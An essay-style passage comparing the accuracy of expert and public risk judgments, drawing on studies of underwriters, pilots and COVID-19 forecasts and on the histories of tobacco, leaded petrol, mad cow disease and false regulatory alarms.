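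People also underestimated how much the death tolls from different causes varied. On the line that best fits the League members' answers, a cause that killed 1,000 times as many people as another was judged only about 250 times as deadly. Students who compared how often common words appear in print didn't underestimate the ratios at all, so large numbers alone don't explain the error. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed many of the errors to how easy some deaths are to remember or imagine, or how much publicity they get. Warning people about these biases didn't help people avoid them.

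The students and the League members also made nearly the same mistakes. Their errors on particular pairs correlated at 0.90 after allowing for the general flattening, so averaging the two groups' judgments would hardly improve on either.

The study included no experts, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better. The psychologist James Shanteau suggested in a commentary that researchers test people with direct knowledge of such deaths, like life insurance analysts. The first reported test came more than twenty years later.

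### Did anyone check whether the experts were right?

By 2001, most researchers assumed that experts judge risks more accurately than the public. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence for this assumption. They even found little evidence that expertise makes people judge risks differently.

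Their main complaint was that hardly anyone had measured accuracy. Several of the studies found that specialists such as toxicologists or nuclear scientists worried less than the public, but had no measure of who was right. Wright and colleagues explain in their 2009 chapter that the belief in experts' superior accuracy rested on Slovic's study, which had 15 experts. Those 15 can hardly have had specialist knowledge of all of mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. The task also didn't make clear to the laypeople that their ratings would be judged against death rates. Oddly, the experts gave 26 of the 30 items higher ratings than any lay group did, although experts in most of the other studies saw less risk than the public. Slovic's experts may only have used a wider range of numbers, since every scale started at 10.

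Rowe and Wright also objected that the experts differed from the laypeople in more than expertise. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, give the example of a Dutch survey about the millennium bug, in which 93% of the computer experts were men, compared with 63% of the laypeople, and 88% were highly educated, compared with 41%. Sex, age and education are all associated with differences in how people judge risk, so a gap between the judgments of two such groups may have little to do with what the experts know.

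These are good reasons to doubt the old studies, but they don't show that laypeople are as accurate as experts. Showing that would require comparing both groups' judgments with the actual risks.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) then ran the kind of test that Shanteau had suggested. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* compared life insurance underwriters with university students. Underwriters decide whether to insure people and on what terms, so deadly conditions are part of their daily work. Both groups judged how likely people are to die of various conditions, and how likely each condition is to kill someone who has it. They gave some answers as direct estimates and others by comparing conditions in pairs.

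Both groups put the conditions in roughly the right order, and both overestimated the chances of death. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters', even for the chance that a condition kills someone who has it, which the chief underwriter said captured the essence of the job. The underwriters were significantly better at judging how many times deadlier one condition was than another, but both groups underestimated the differences, as the League members had in 1978.

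The underwriters were only slightly more accurate than the students, and averaging the two groups' judgments would not have removed the errors they shared.

### When does experience make people accurate?

The underwriters' modest results fit an explanation that Fergus Bolger and George Wright proposed in 1994. They reviewed studies of expert judgment and found good performance in six and poor performance in nine. They argued that experts do well when a task resembles their normal work and that work allows them to learn. Learning requires good data and reliable feedback on whether past judgments were right. It is also easier when what they are judging doesn't keep changing.

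Weather forecasters have most of these advantages. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service start with a lot of data, including the output of statistical models, and they state probabilities every day. They soon find out whether it rained, and their forecasts can't change the weather, which makes it easier to learn from the results. For some kinds of weather, their forecasts have been more accurate than those produced by the available statistical methods.

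In many other jobs, acting on a prediction hides whether it was right. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn gave the example of a busy waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them poor service. They tip badly, and the waiter feels vindicated. A regulator who bans a chemical has a similar problem, because nobody will find out how many people it would have harmed.

Feedback doesn't help people who ignore it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet one study found them no better calibrated than laypeople about how often certain hands come up, apparently because they have no reason to keep track. Underwriters may want to learn from their mistakes, but their feedback can come too late. A customer may die 20 years into a 25-year policy, long after everyone has forgotten the original decision.

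Serious accidents are too rare to provide daily feedback, but Thomson and colleagues argue that experts can learn about them from accident reports. When a Turkish military helicopter has an accident, a committee investigates and sends its report to every unit, and the pilots discuss it. The chance of a particular mechanical failure also tends to stay fairly constant for years, so old reports remain useful.

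To test this, Thomson and colleagues compared 36 experienced pilots, averaging 2,412 flying hours, with 28 trainees, averaging 55. All were men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school, which avoided most of the differences that Rowe and Wright had criticised. They rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The pilots' ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with how often the incidents occurred, while the trainees' was −0.04, or practically no relation.

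So experience helped, though 0.29 is low for people whose lives depend on these risks. It is low partly because the pilots, like the laypeople in Slovic's study, didn't judge risk by frequency alone. Among equally common incidents, they gave higher ratings to those they thought more likely to injure or kill someone. The trainees may have overestimated rare incidents because their instructors discussed rare and common causes about equally. The comparison is weaker evidence about the general public, since even the trainees were studying flight safety.

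When a disaster has never happened, experts have no accident reports to learn from, but they may still know how its parts behave, as the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Wright and colleagues conclude in their 2009 chapter that experts who can't learn from outcomes are likely to judge risk as poorly as the public, which seems too strong as a general rule.

### An epidemic, world politics and a typing task

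In April 2020, 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public made four forecasts about COVID-19 for the end of the year. The experts were mainly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared the forecasts with what happened. The table gives each group's median forecast and, as an even split, the geometric mean of the two medians.

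| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Public | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 24,500 |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 1 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 19.5 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 22.4 |

The experts came closer than the public, and closer than the even split, on all four questions. The arithmetic mean did no better than the experts on any of them. On three of them, both groups were wrong in the same direction, so any weight on the public would have made the estimate worse. The true value lay between the two groups' medians only for the British death rate per infection, where the ideal weight on the public was about 15%.

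The experts were still far too sure of themselves. Everyone gave a range they thought was 75% likely to contain the answer. The experts' ranges contained it only 36% to 57% of the time, depending on the question, and the public's 8% to 20%. Similar overconfidence appears elsewhere in public health. In *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025), experts' forecasts of whether H3 influenza would dominate allowed for less uncertainty than a computer model's.

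The experts in the COVID-19 study had volunteered through social media, so they may not represent their professions. The figures treated as the true numbers of infections and death rates are also estimates. But some of the gaps are too large for these limitations to matter much. The public's median guess for infections was about a twenty-fifth of the estimated total, and even the most numerate quarter of the public guessed only 800,000.

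In politics, specialist knowledge seems to help less. Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a long study of people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They predicted events in their own specialities no better than experts from other specialities did, and simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, usually beat both groups. The experts did beat undergraduates, which suggests that some knowledge of world affairs helps a good deal but further specialisation adds little. An outsider who wants a second opinion on a political risk might therefore do better to ask a well-informed generalist than a narrower specialist or the public.

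DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested academics on something closer to their own work. Nearly 10,000 online workers had spent ten minutes alternately pressing the "a" and "b" keys. The task had 18 versions, each with different payments or other encouragement. The researchers revealed the results of three versions and asked 208 economists and psychologists to predict the other 15. They also asked PhD students, undergraduates, business students and 762 people from the platform used for the experiment to make the same predictions.

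The academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. The academics also predicted the scores more accurately than the undergraduates, the business students or the online workers. But professors with more citations were no more accurate, and full professors were, if anything, slightly less accurate than assistant professors. Having worked on the specific topic made no difference either.

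The academics' advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at whether people had put the 15 versions in the right order. The order implied by the academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.83 with the true order, compared with 0.95 for the online workers. Many of the workers had misjudged how many points people would score in general, but not which kinds of encouragement worked best. They may also have known something that the academics didn't, because they do paid tasks on the same platform.

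The students in the underwriter test also got the order roughly right and the numbers badly wrong. If an error affects all of a group's answers equally, you can correct it with a few known results and keep the ranking. That would work for the online workers, but it wouldn't have fixed the errors of the students in 1978, who got the order itself wrong by putting accidents above strokes and tornadoes above asthma. The public's ranking of hazards is more likely to be useful when people have experience of all of them than when they know some mainly from the news.

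### How do experts' jobs affect their errors?

Even where experts can learn, their jobs may push their judgments in one direction. *Intuitive toxicology* reports a survey of members of the Society of Toxicology and the public. Toxicologists' views differed greatly from laypeople's, but they also differed between toxicologists who worked in industry, universities and government. Either their jobs had influenced their views, or people with different views had chosen different jobs. In both cases, members of a panel drawn entirely from one kind of employer will share some errors. Funding could have the same effect if a scientist's grants depend on a hazard seeming serious, or on a product seeming safe.

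Training can also make experts agree without making them accurate. Insurers judge junior underwriters by how closely their decisions match those of senior colleagues. If the seniors overestimate a risk, the juniors learn to overestimate it too. Suppose this raises the correlation between underwriters' errors from 0.3 to 0.6. Ten underwriters are then worth only 1.6 independent judges instead of 2.7, even though they agree more.

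Who enters a field and who stays may also matter. In five imaginary situations, the helicopter pilots and trainees with more flying hours were more likely to choose the riskier option, such as making a detour to collect casualties after a generator had failed. The correlation was 0.42. Thomson and colleagues suggest that skill had made the experienced pilots overconfident, but cautious people may also be less likely to stay in the job. Selection can also work in the other direction, since people who already worry about human extinction are probably more likely to become specialists in it. This may help explain why so many of the experts in the 2022 tournament had links to effective altruism.

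If experts lean one way and the public leans the other, the public deserves more weight. When the public's typical error is twice the experts' and the two groups' errors are uncorrelated, the best weight for the public is 20%. If opposite biases bring the correlation down to −0.5, the best weight rises to 29%. The combined estimate's typical error is then 35% smaller than the experts' alone, and with an equal split it is 13% smaller.

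That is a good reason to split the difference, but only when the two groups err in opposite directions. The underwriters and the students both overestimated the risk of death, and in April 2020 both the experts and the public expected far too few deaths from COVID-19. An outsider who suspects that a manufacturer's toxicologists are too relaxed about a solvent could start by asking toxicologists at a university or a government agency, who can read the same animal studies but don't work for the manufacturer.

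## What happened with tobacco, leaded petrol and mad cow disease?

The history of tobacco, leaded petrol and mad cow disease only partly supports the common claim that the public recognised these dangers before the experts did. The public was slower than the leading researchers to accept that smoking causes lung cancer, and the people who best predicted the harm from leaded petrol were specialists. The claim fits mad cow disease better, though some people feared far more deaths than occurred. Where the public did recognise a danger first, an outsider at the time would have gained by giving its judgment some weight. But all three cases are famous because the harm was real, so they can't show how often public alarm is right.

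### Who suspected cigarettes before 1950?

In the early twentieth century, 15 US states banned the sale, manufacture, possession or use of cigarettes. According to the Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), the campaigners against cigarettes were temperance advocates, religious leaders and health reformers. They worried mostly about morals, especially those of women and the young, and linked cigarettes to alcohol and narcotics. In 1929 Hugh Cumming, then Surgeon General and himself a smoker, warned that too much smoking caused nervousness and insomnia in young women.

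None of this was evidence about lung cancer, which was then very rare. Alton Ochsner, later a chest surgeon, remembered that as a medical student in 1910 he went to see the autopsy of a lung cancer patient because he might not get another chance. Temperance campaigners would have condemned cigarettes whether or not they caused cancer, so their opposition had a likelihood ratio of about 1. An outsider who moved towards their view in 1920 would have got closer to the truth only by luck.

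The early evidence linking smoking to cancer came from specialists. In 1939 a German researcher, F. H. Müller, reported that only 3 of 86 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14 of 86 healthy men of similar ages. That year Ochsner and a fellow surgeon, Michael DeBakey, suggested that inhaled smoke was probably causing the growing number of cases they saw. Many doctors still thought lung cancer only seemed to be increasing because diagnosis had improved.

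The best evidence that the public was ahead is a Gallup poll from 1949, a year before the main studies, in which 60% of American adults said that cigarette smoking was harmful. But Gallup points out that follow-up questions suggest people then meant something less serious by "harmful" than they do today. In January 1954, according to polls collected in *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018), 70% of Americans thought smoking was harmful but only 39% thought it was one of the causes of lung cancer, so at least three in ten believed in some harm without accepting the link to cancer. Gallup first asked about lung cancer that year, so nobody knows how many people suspected it before the studies appeared.

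### What did the 1950 studies show?

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Richard Doll, a doctor, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, began looking for the cause in 1948. Both smoked, and they expected the cause to be road tar or car exhaust, according to Thun's *When truth is unwelcome*.

Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, compared 709 lung cancer patients with 709 patients who had other diseases. The two patients in each pair were of the same sex and age group, and nearly always from the same hospital. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 had never been smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men with other diseases. The odds of lung cancer were therefore about 14 times as high for male smokers as for male non-smokers. The risk grew roughly in proportion to the number of cigarettes smoked.

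The interviewers might have pressed harder for a history of smoking when they thought a patient had lung cancer. Doll and Hill could check this because the interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 other patients had the disease. Those patients' recorded smoking habits matched those of the patients without lung cancer, so the interviewers' beliefs had made little difference. Doll and Hill also considered whether lung cancer might cause people to smoke, or whether something else might cause both. The patients had started smoking long before they fell ill, and Doll and Hill could think of no plausible common cause. They concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing lung cancer.

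Ernst Wynder, who began his research as a medical student, and the well-known surgeon Evarts Graham had published similar results in the United States a few months earlier. Only 1.3% of their 605 male patients with the main types of lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with an expected 14.6% among other hospital patients of the same ages. In all, five such studies appeared within nine months. The *British Medical Journal* printed Doll and Hill's paper with an editorial, *Cigarettes and Cancer* (1950), which called smoking "the most likely" of the proposed causes.

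### Why did so many doctors disagree?

Thun reports that doctors and scientists were as unreceptive to the findings on smoking and lung cancer as the general public, because most of them smoked. Graham's senior associate was puffing on a cigarette when he declared that smoking didn't cause lung cancer. In May 1955 Elmer Hess, the president-elect of the American Medical Association, said on television that he didn't think cigarettes had much to do with the disease. He added that he had smoked all his life without much harm, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Causes of Lung Cancer*. Wynder said on the same programme that smoking was a major cause.

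Other doubts were about the method. Many doctors distrusted a conclusion based on statistics from outside the laboratory, and some senior statisticians also had concerns, as *Skepticism, statistical methods, and the cigarette* (2004) recounts. Doll and Hill had found that patients who inhaled were no more likely to have lung cancer than those who didn't, which is odd if smoke causes it. The statistician Ronald Fisher emphasized this result and suggested that a gene might make people both want to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer. Fisher was a formidable scientist, but he also smoked a pipe and advised the tobacco industry.

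In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues published an answer to the gene theory. If a gene were the entire reason that smokers got lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. A gene that was only twice as common could at most double their rate. Nobody had found a gene, or anything else, that differed so much between the two groups.

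By then researchers had evidence beyond what sick people told them about their past. In June 1954 the American Cancer Society announced the first results of a study that had followed 180,000 older men, in which heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar non-smokers. Doll and Hill found much the same among British doctors. Wynder and Graham had also produced tumours in about half of the mice whose skin they painted with tar from cigarettes. These studies had different weaknesses, so one mistake could not easily explain all their results.

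Most specialists who studied the question agreed by the late 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1957, a group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute concluded that the evidence showed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that smoking was a cause, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The British government accepted Doll and Hill's conclusion the same year. In 1959, Surgeon General Leroy Burney called smoking the principal cause of the increase in lung cancer, but the editor of the American Medical Association's journal replied that the research was insufficient, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *AMA Takes No Stand Against Smoking*. In a 1960 poll for the American Cancer Society, only about a third of American doctors called smoking a major cause of lung cancer.

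Even doctors who accepted the findings could be slow to tell the public. *Medicine and the Public* (Berridge 2007) describes how a doctor asked the Royal College of Physicians in 1956 to make a statement about smoking. Its president, Lord Brain, replied that every doctor must already know about Doll and Hill's work, and that he doubted whether the college should advise the public. The college published a report in 1962, under another president. An outsider who took its earlier silence as doubt about the findings would have been mistaken.

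### Did the public get there first?

By June 1954, 90% of Americans had heard reports that smoking might cause lung cancer. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* (Smith, 2008) reports that cigarette consumption fell by 6% that year but soon rose again. The table shows how slowly people came to believe that smoking caused the disease.

| Year | Finding or official conclusion | US adults who called smoking a cause of lung cancer |
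|---|---|---|
| 1954 | First results from the study of 180,000 men | 39% |
| 1957 | American study group and British government accept the link | 47–50% |
| 1959 | Surgeon General Burney calls smoking the principal cause | 55% |
| 1962 | Royal College of Physicians report | 47% |
| 1964 | Surgeon General's committee report | 62% |

The 1964 committee set out five tests for deciding whether a link was causal, including whether different studies agreed and how strong the link was. It concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men and mattered far more than any other factor. The share of people who believed that smoking caused lung cancer had been 53% the previous July, and it reached 81% only in 1977. Doctors seem to have given up smoking somewhat earlier than everyone else. According to Gallup, the share of American adults who smoked stayed between 40% and 45% until 1972.

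The public therefore lagged behind the researchers, though perhaps not behind the average doctor. (The questions differed, and more people will call something "one of the causes" than "a major cause".) Suppose an outsider in early 1954 thought that Doll and Hill would put the chance that smoking causes lung cancer at 95%. Of the Americans who gave a definite answer, 57% said it did. A share of the population isn't a credence, but if the outsider had treated it as one and given it equal weight by taking the geometric average of the odds, they would have ended up at 83%, further from the truth than the researchers' 95%.

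Splitting the difference with the tobacco companies would have been much worse. In December 1953 their executives met and agreed on a joint strategy with the help of a public relations firm. They set up a research committee and hired a respected scientist, Clarence Cook Little, who spent years publicly casting doubt on the evidence. If Little had appeared to hold a credence of 5% that smoking causes lung cancer, averaging it with Doll and Hill's 95% would have given 50%. The companies could succeed without persuading anyone that cigarettes were safe, as long as people saw two groups of scientists and settled on a view halfway between them.

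Tobacco companies would have denied the link between smoking and disease whether or not it was real, so their denials were no evidence against it. Outsiders could guess this from who was paying, but proof came decades later, when lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of internal documents. The European Environment Agency observes that the documents revealed the industry's hidden role in manipulating research, and that outsiders have no comparable access to most other industries.

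### Leaded petrol

In 1923 General Motors began selling petrol with tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking. In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive began to hallucinate and have convulsions. Five died and more than 30 fell ill. Newspapers called the substance "loony gas", and New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol. Nobody polled the public, but the bans and headlines show widespread alarm.

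The alarm was about acute poisoning. The workers had inhaled or touched concentrated tetraethyl lead, which drivers and pedestrians would never encounter. The manufacturers could fairly reply that the deaths showed a danger in the factory, not in the street. They also had a study by the federal Bureau of Mines, in which animals breathed exhaust from leaded petrol for months without obvious harm. But General Motors had paid for that study, and under the agreement, the company's side could approve the results before publication.

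Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from exhaust would build up in city streets and poison people so gradually that leaded petrol would be everywhere before anyone noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning at work, also thought the lead additive was too dangerous to use. Both spoke at a conference that Surgeon General Cumming called in Washington in May 1925. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor who worked for the additive's manufacturers, argued that nobody had shown any harm to the public, and that fears alone were no reason to give up a valuable product. He said the manufacturers would stop if someone produced evidence of harm.

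Cumming appointed a committee of seven, whose researchers examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers who had used leaded petrol and others who had not. They found no clear cases of lead poisoning from leaded petrol. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that the industry followed safety rules. It also warned that longer and wider use might cause harm that the study couldn't have detected, and urged the government to continue the research. Sales resumed, but the government did not continue the research.

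The committee's study was weak evidence against Henderson's prediction, because few of the men can have used leaded petrol for much more than two years. Suppose the chance of seeing no illness in that time was 95% if leaded petrol was harmless and 90% if it was a slow poison. The likelihood ratio would be 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so someone who thought it 50% likely that leaded petrol was a slow poison should have lowered that to about 49%. An outsider who took the study to show that leaded petrol was safe would have done better to move halfway towards Henderson's view, and better still to ask whether the study could have detected the harm Henderson predicted.

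In the following decades, the manufacturers paid for most of the research. Kehoe ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from Ethyl, which sold the additive, and from General Motors and DuPont. He found lead in nearly everyone he tested, including Mexican villagers living far from traffic. He concluded that some lead in the body was natural, that people excreted it as fast as they took it in, and that it was harmless below a certain level. Other specialists relied on this work. If these specialists' errors had a correlation of 0.9, a panel of 20 of them would have been only as informative as 1.1 independent judges.

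The public couldn't correct that mistake because it had stopped worrying. By the mid-1930s, about 90% of the petrol sold in the United States contained lead. An outsider who averaged expert and lay opinion in 1950 would have been wrongly reassured, because both groups underestimated the risk.

The challenge eventually came from outside toxicology. Clair Patterson was a geochemist who had used lead to measure the age of the Earth, and lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that Kehoe had confused typical levels of lead with natural ones. Everyone Kehoe had tested, including the villagers, had been exposed to lead that people had dug up and spread around. Patterson estimated that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount.

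It was still unclear whether such amounts of lead did any harm. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported on lead in the baby teeth of schoolchildren near Boston, none of whom had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. Those with the most lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least, after allowing for differences between their families. Critics, some backed by industry, attacked the analysis for years, but studies of other children found similar effects.

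American regulators had by then begun to reduce the lead in petrol, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that cleaned new cars' exhaust. Between 1976 and 1980 the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. This was strong evidence that much of the lead in their blood had come from cars. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it in 2021.

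So the public was alarmed about the right product in 1924, but for a reason that had little to do with the eventual harm. Henderson and Hamilton, who had the better argument, were experts. An outsider in 1925 needed a way to compare specialists who worked for the manufacturers with those who didn't.

### Mad cow disease

In November 1986, British vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). They soon traced its spread to feed that contained the remains of other animals. In 1988 the government asked four scientists led by the zoologist Richard Southwood, none of them a specialist in such diseases, whether BSE might threaten people.

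Their report of February 1989 called the risk to humans "remote". They reasoned mainly from scrapie, a similar disease in sheep. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for more than 200 years without any sign of catching it, and the group thought BSE was probably scrapie that had passed to cattle. But they added that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong, and that it might take a decade or more to be sure. They also recommended keeping certain cattle organs out of baby food. The government went further in November 1989 and banned the brains, spinal cords and other risky organs of cattle from all human food.

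Ministers and officials often repeated the word "remote" and left out the warning. In May 1990, vets announced that a pet cat had died of a spongiform brain disease never before recorded in domestic cats. Many schools stopped serving beef, and sales fell. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. The Chief Medical Officer, Donald Acheson, said everyone could safely eat British beef.

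The cat was evidence against the Southwood group's argument, which depended on BSE infecting the same animals as scrapie, and people who had never heard of scrapie could understand it. Suppose that a cattle disease able to infect people is five times as likely to infect cats as one that isn't. An outsider who had read "remote" as 1% should have raised that to 4.8% after hearing about the cat. Some scientists also dissented, including Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds who had been calling for the slaughter of all infected herds. Most specialists thought he was exaggerating.

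On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that doctors had found ten unusual cases of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease that mostly affects older people. All ten patients had been under 42. The government's advisers thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE, or mad cow disease, before the 1989 ban on risky organs. Beef sales dropped by about 40% almost at once, and the European Union banned exports of British beef. Later experiments showed that the new variant of CJD and BSE had the same distinctive features in mice, which left little doubt that people had caught it from cattle.

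A public inquiry led by the judge Nicholas Phillips reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials believed that the risk was remote. But they were so anxious to avoid panic that they ran what the inquiry called a campaign of reassurance, which it judged to be a mistake. They had presented the Southwood report as a scientific demonstration that beef was safe, although it was meant as a provisional judgment. The inquiry also rejected the theory that BSE was scrapie in cattle, which had been the main reason for calling the risk remote.

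An outsider in 1990 therefore had two reasons to discount official statements. The scientists had relied on one analogy, so their agreement added little evidence beyond the analogy itself, and officials then removed the scientists' doubts before passing the message on. Taken literally, a statement that beef is safe means that the probability of harm is zero, and if you average log odds, the result stays at zero however worried the public is. An outsider who read the Southwood report would have seen the risk described as small, along with a clear warning.

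If that outsider had read "remote" as 1% and thought worried shoppers would say 50%, splitting the difference with the geometric mean of the odds would have given 9%. Because BSE did infect people, 9% would have been a better estimate than 1%, and the arithmetic mean, about 25%, would have been better still.

Early warnings about mad cow disease greatly overestimated the number of human deaths. In March 1996, newspapers carried warnings of up to 500,000. In 1997 the epidemiologist Simon Cousens and colleagues calculated that the eventual total could be anywhere from 75 to 80,000, and in 2000 a group at Oxford put the maximum at about 136,000. By the mid-2020s the British total was 178, with only a handful of deaths since 2010, so the highest warning was about 2,800 times the actual number.

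Nobody could have known this in 1996, because it depended on how long the disease takes to develop and how easily people catch it. Cousens and colleagues were right to give such a wide range. But someone who wanted a single number from it would have been far closer with the geometric mean (about 2,400, too high by a factor of 14) than with the arithmetic mean (about 40,000, too high by a factor of 225).

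More people may die. Nearly all the victims had the same version of one gene, and people with other versions may take longer to fall ill. A survey of more than 32,000 stored appendixes, published in 2013, found traces of the abnormal protein in 16, or about one in 2,000. Most of those carriers may never become ill, and a second wave on the scale of the old projections now looks very unlikely.

With 178 deaths in a population of about 58 million, the average person's risk was about one in 330,000, close to the lifetime risk of death by lightning that the Forecasting Research Institute showed its graduates. So a shopper could correctly think both that BSE could infect people and that beef was very unlikely to kill them. The 1989 ban helped keep that risk low. Averaging "beef is safe" with "beef will kill thousands" confuses whether BSE could infect people with how many it would kill. An outsider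 had good reason to believe the worried side about infection without believing it about the number of deaths.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In May 1986, heavy rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in northwest England. Officials at first said there was nothing to worry about. But on 20 June they banned farmers from moving or slaughtering sheep in the affected areas, and expected the ban to last about three weeks. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers over the next few years and described what happened.

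The scientists had based their forecast on lowland clay soils, which bind caesium so that grass takes up little of it. The acid, peaty soil of the fells leaves caesium available to plants. Sheep kept eating the caesium and returning it to the ground, and contamination in many flocks stayed above the limit. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and the last restrictions in Cumbria ended in 2012.

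Farmers had practical knowledge that the scientists lacked. When officials suggested feeding sheep straw to keep them off contaminated grass, farmers replied that hill sheep would hardly touch it. In one experiment, scientists spread a clay mineral at different strengths on fenced plots to see whether it reduced contamination in the sheep grazing there. Farmers pointed out that hill sheep are used to roaming open fells and would lose condition inside fences, which would spoil the comparison. The scientists ignored them, and later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

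Many farmers also suspected that some of the contamination was older and came from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear site, where a reactor fire had released radioactive material in 1957. Officials insisted that it came from Chernobyl, because the mixture of caesium isotopes fitted a recent release. They later acknowledged that only about half of the caesium in the area came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had no isotope measurements, but they had lived beside the site for decades and remembered how secretive the authorities had been about the fire.

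The farmers' knowledge of sheep and land was separate evidence that an outsider should add to the experts' own. But a farmer who knew how sheep behave behind a fence didn't necessarily know how long caesium stays available in peat. Averaging the scientists' three weeks with a farmer's guess would have treated both as estimates of the same thing and made no use of what the farmer knew. The scientists needed to ask the farmers about the sheep before designing the experiment, and to test the soil on the fells before promising three weeks.

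## How often is public alarm right when experts are calm?

The public can be right to worry while officials are calm, as it was about mad cow disease. But even a long list of such cases leaves out the false alarms. To judge a new alarm, an outsider also needs to know how often people become alarmed about things that turn out to be harmless.

Suppose experts consider 1,000 products safe, but 50 of them are harmful. If the public becomes alarmed about 80% of the harmful products and 20% of the harmless ones, there will be 40 true alarms and 190 false ones. A product that alarms the public then has a 40/230, or about 17%, chance of being harmful, compared with 5% for all 1,000 products. If the public were more easily frightened and became alarmed about 60% of the harmless products, there would still be 40 true alarms, but 570 false ones.

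| | Alarm about 20% of harmless products | Alarm about 60% of harmless products |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 40 | 40 |
| False alarms | 190 | 570 |
| Probability of harm if the public is alarmed | 17% | 6.6% |
| Probability of harm if the public is calm | 1.3% | 2.6% |

Both columns contain the same 40 vindicated warnings, so a historian who collected only those could not tell the columns apart. In the first column, the public is 4 times as likely to be alarmed about a harmful product as about a harmless one, compared with 1.33 times in the second. This likelihood ratio would have to be above 19 for an alarm to make harm more likely than not, so the public could be alarmed about no more than 4% of the harmless products.

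The 5% already takes into account the experts' opinion that the product is safe. If the experts also properly considered the public's worry in forming that opinion, the answer stays at 5%.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle, which favours acting against a serious possible harm before there is proof, say it leads governments to regulate imaginary risks. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, European Environment Agency, 2013) tested this by reviewing 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators of overreacting.

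They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for example with a ban or a warning label. Later evidence also had to give at least "high confidence", defined as 67–95%, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
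| Real risk | 28 | Evidence shows a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People raised an alarm but regulators did not act | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics considered one harm and overlooked others | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | The case meets both conditions | Saccharin |

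The study does not measure how often public alarm is wrong, although Irish Environment, an online magazine, concluded from it that false alarms are rare. Hansen and Tickner found their cases by searching for terms like "over-regulation" and "health scares" and by interviewing experts, and most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation. Such a list would leave out alarms that everyone now accepts as justified and scares that people forgot within a month.

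The definition of a false positive also excludes many failed alarms, because it leaves out cases where the public panics about something harmless and regulators sensibly do nothing. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but anyone asking how often public alarm is right needs to count those cases. Some of the unregulated alarms were justified, such as the one about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Leaving aside the 13 cases about trade-offs and narrow definitions, 75 remain. The share of false alarms among them would be 5% if all the unregulated and unresolved alarms were justified, and 63% if none were.

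Three of the four accepted cases weren't mainly public alarms. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as it had been the year before. In 1977 the government required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. The mechanism now seems irrelevant to humans.

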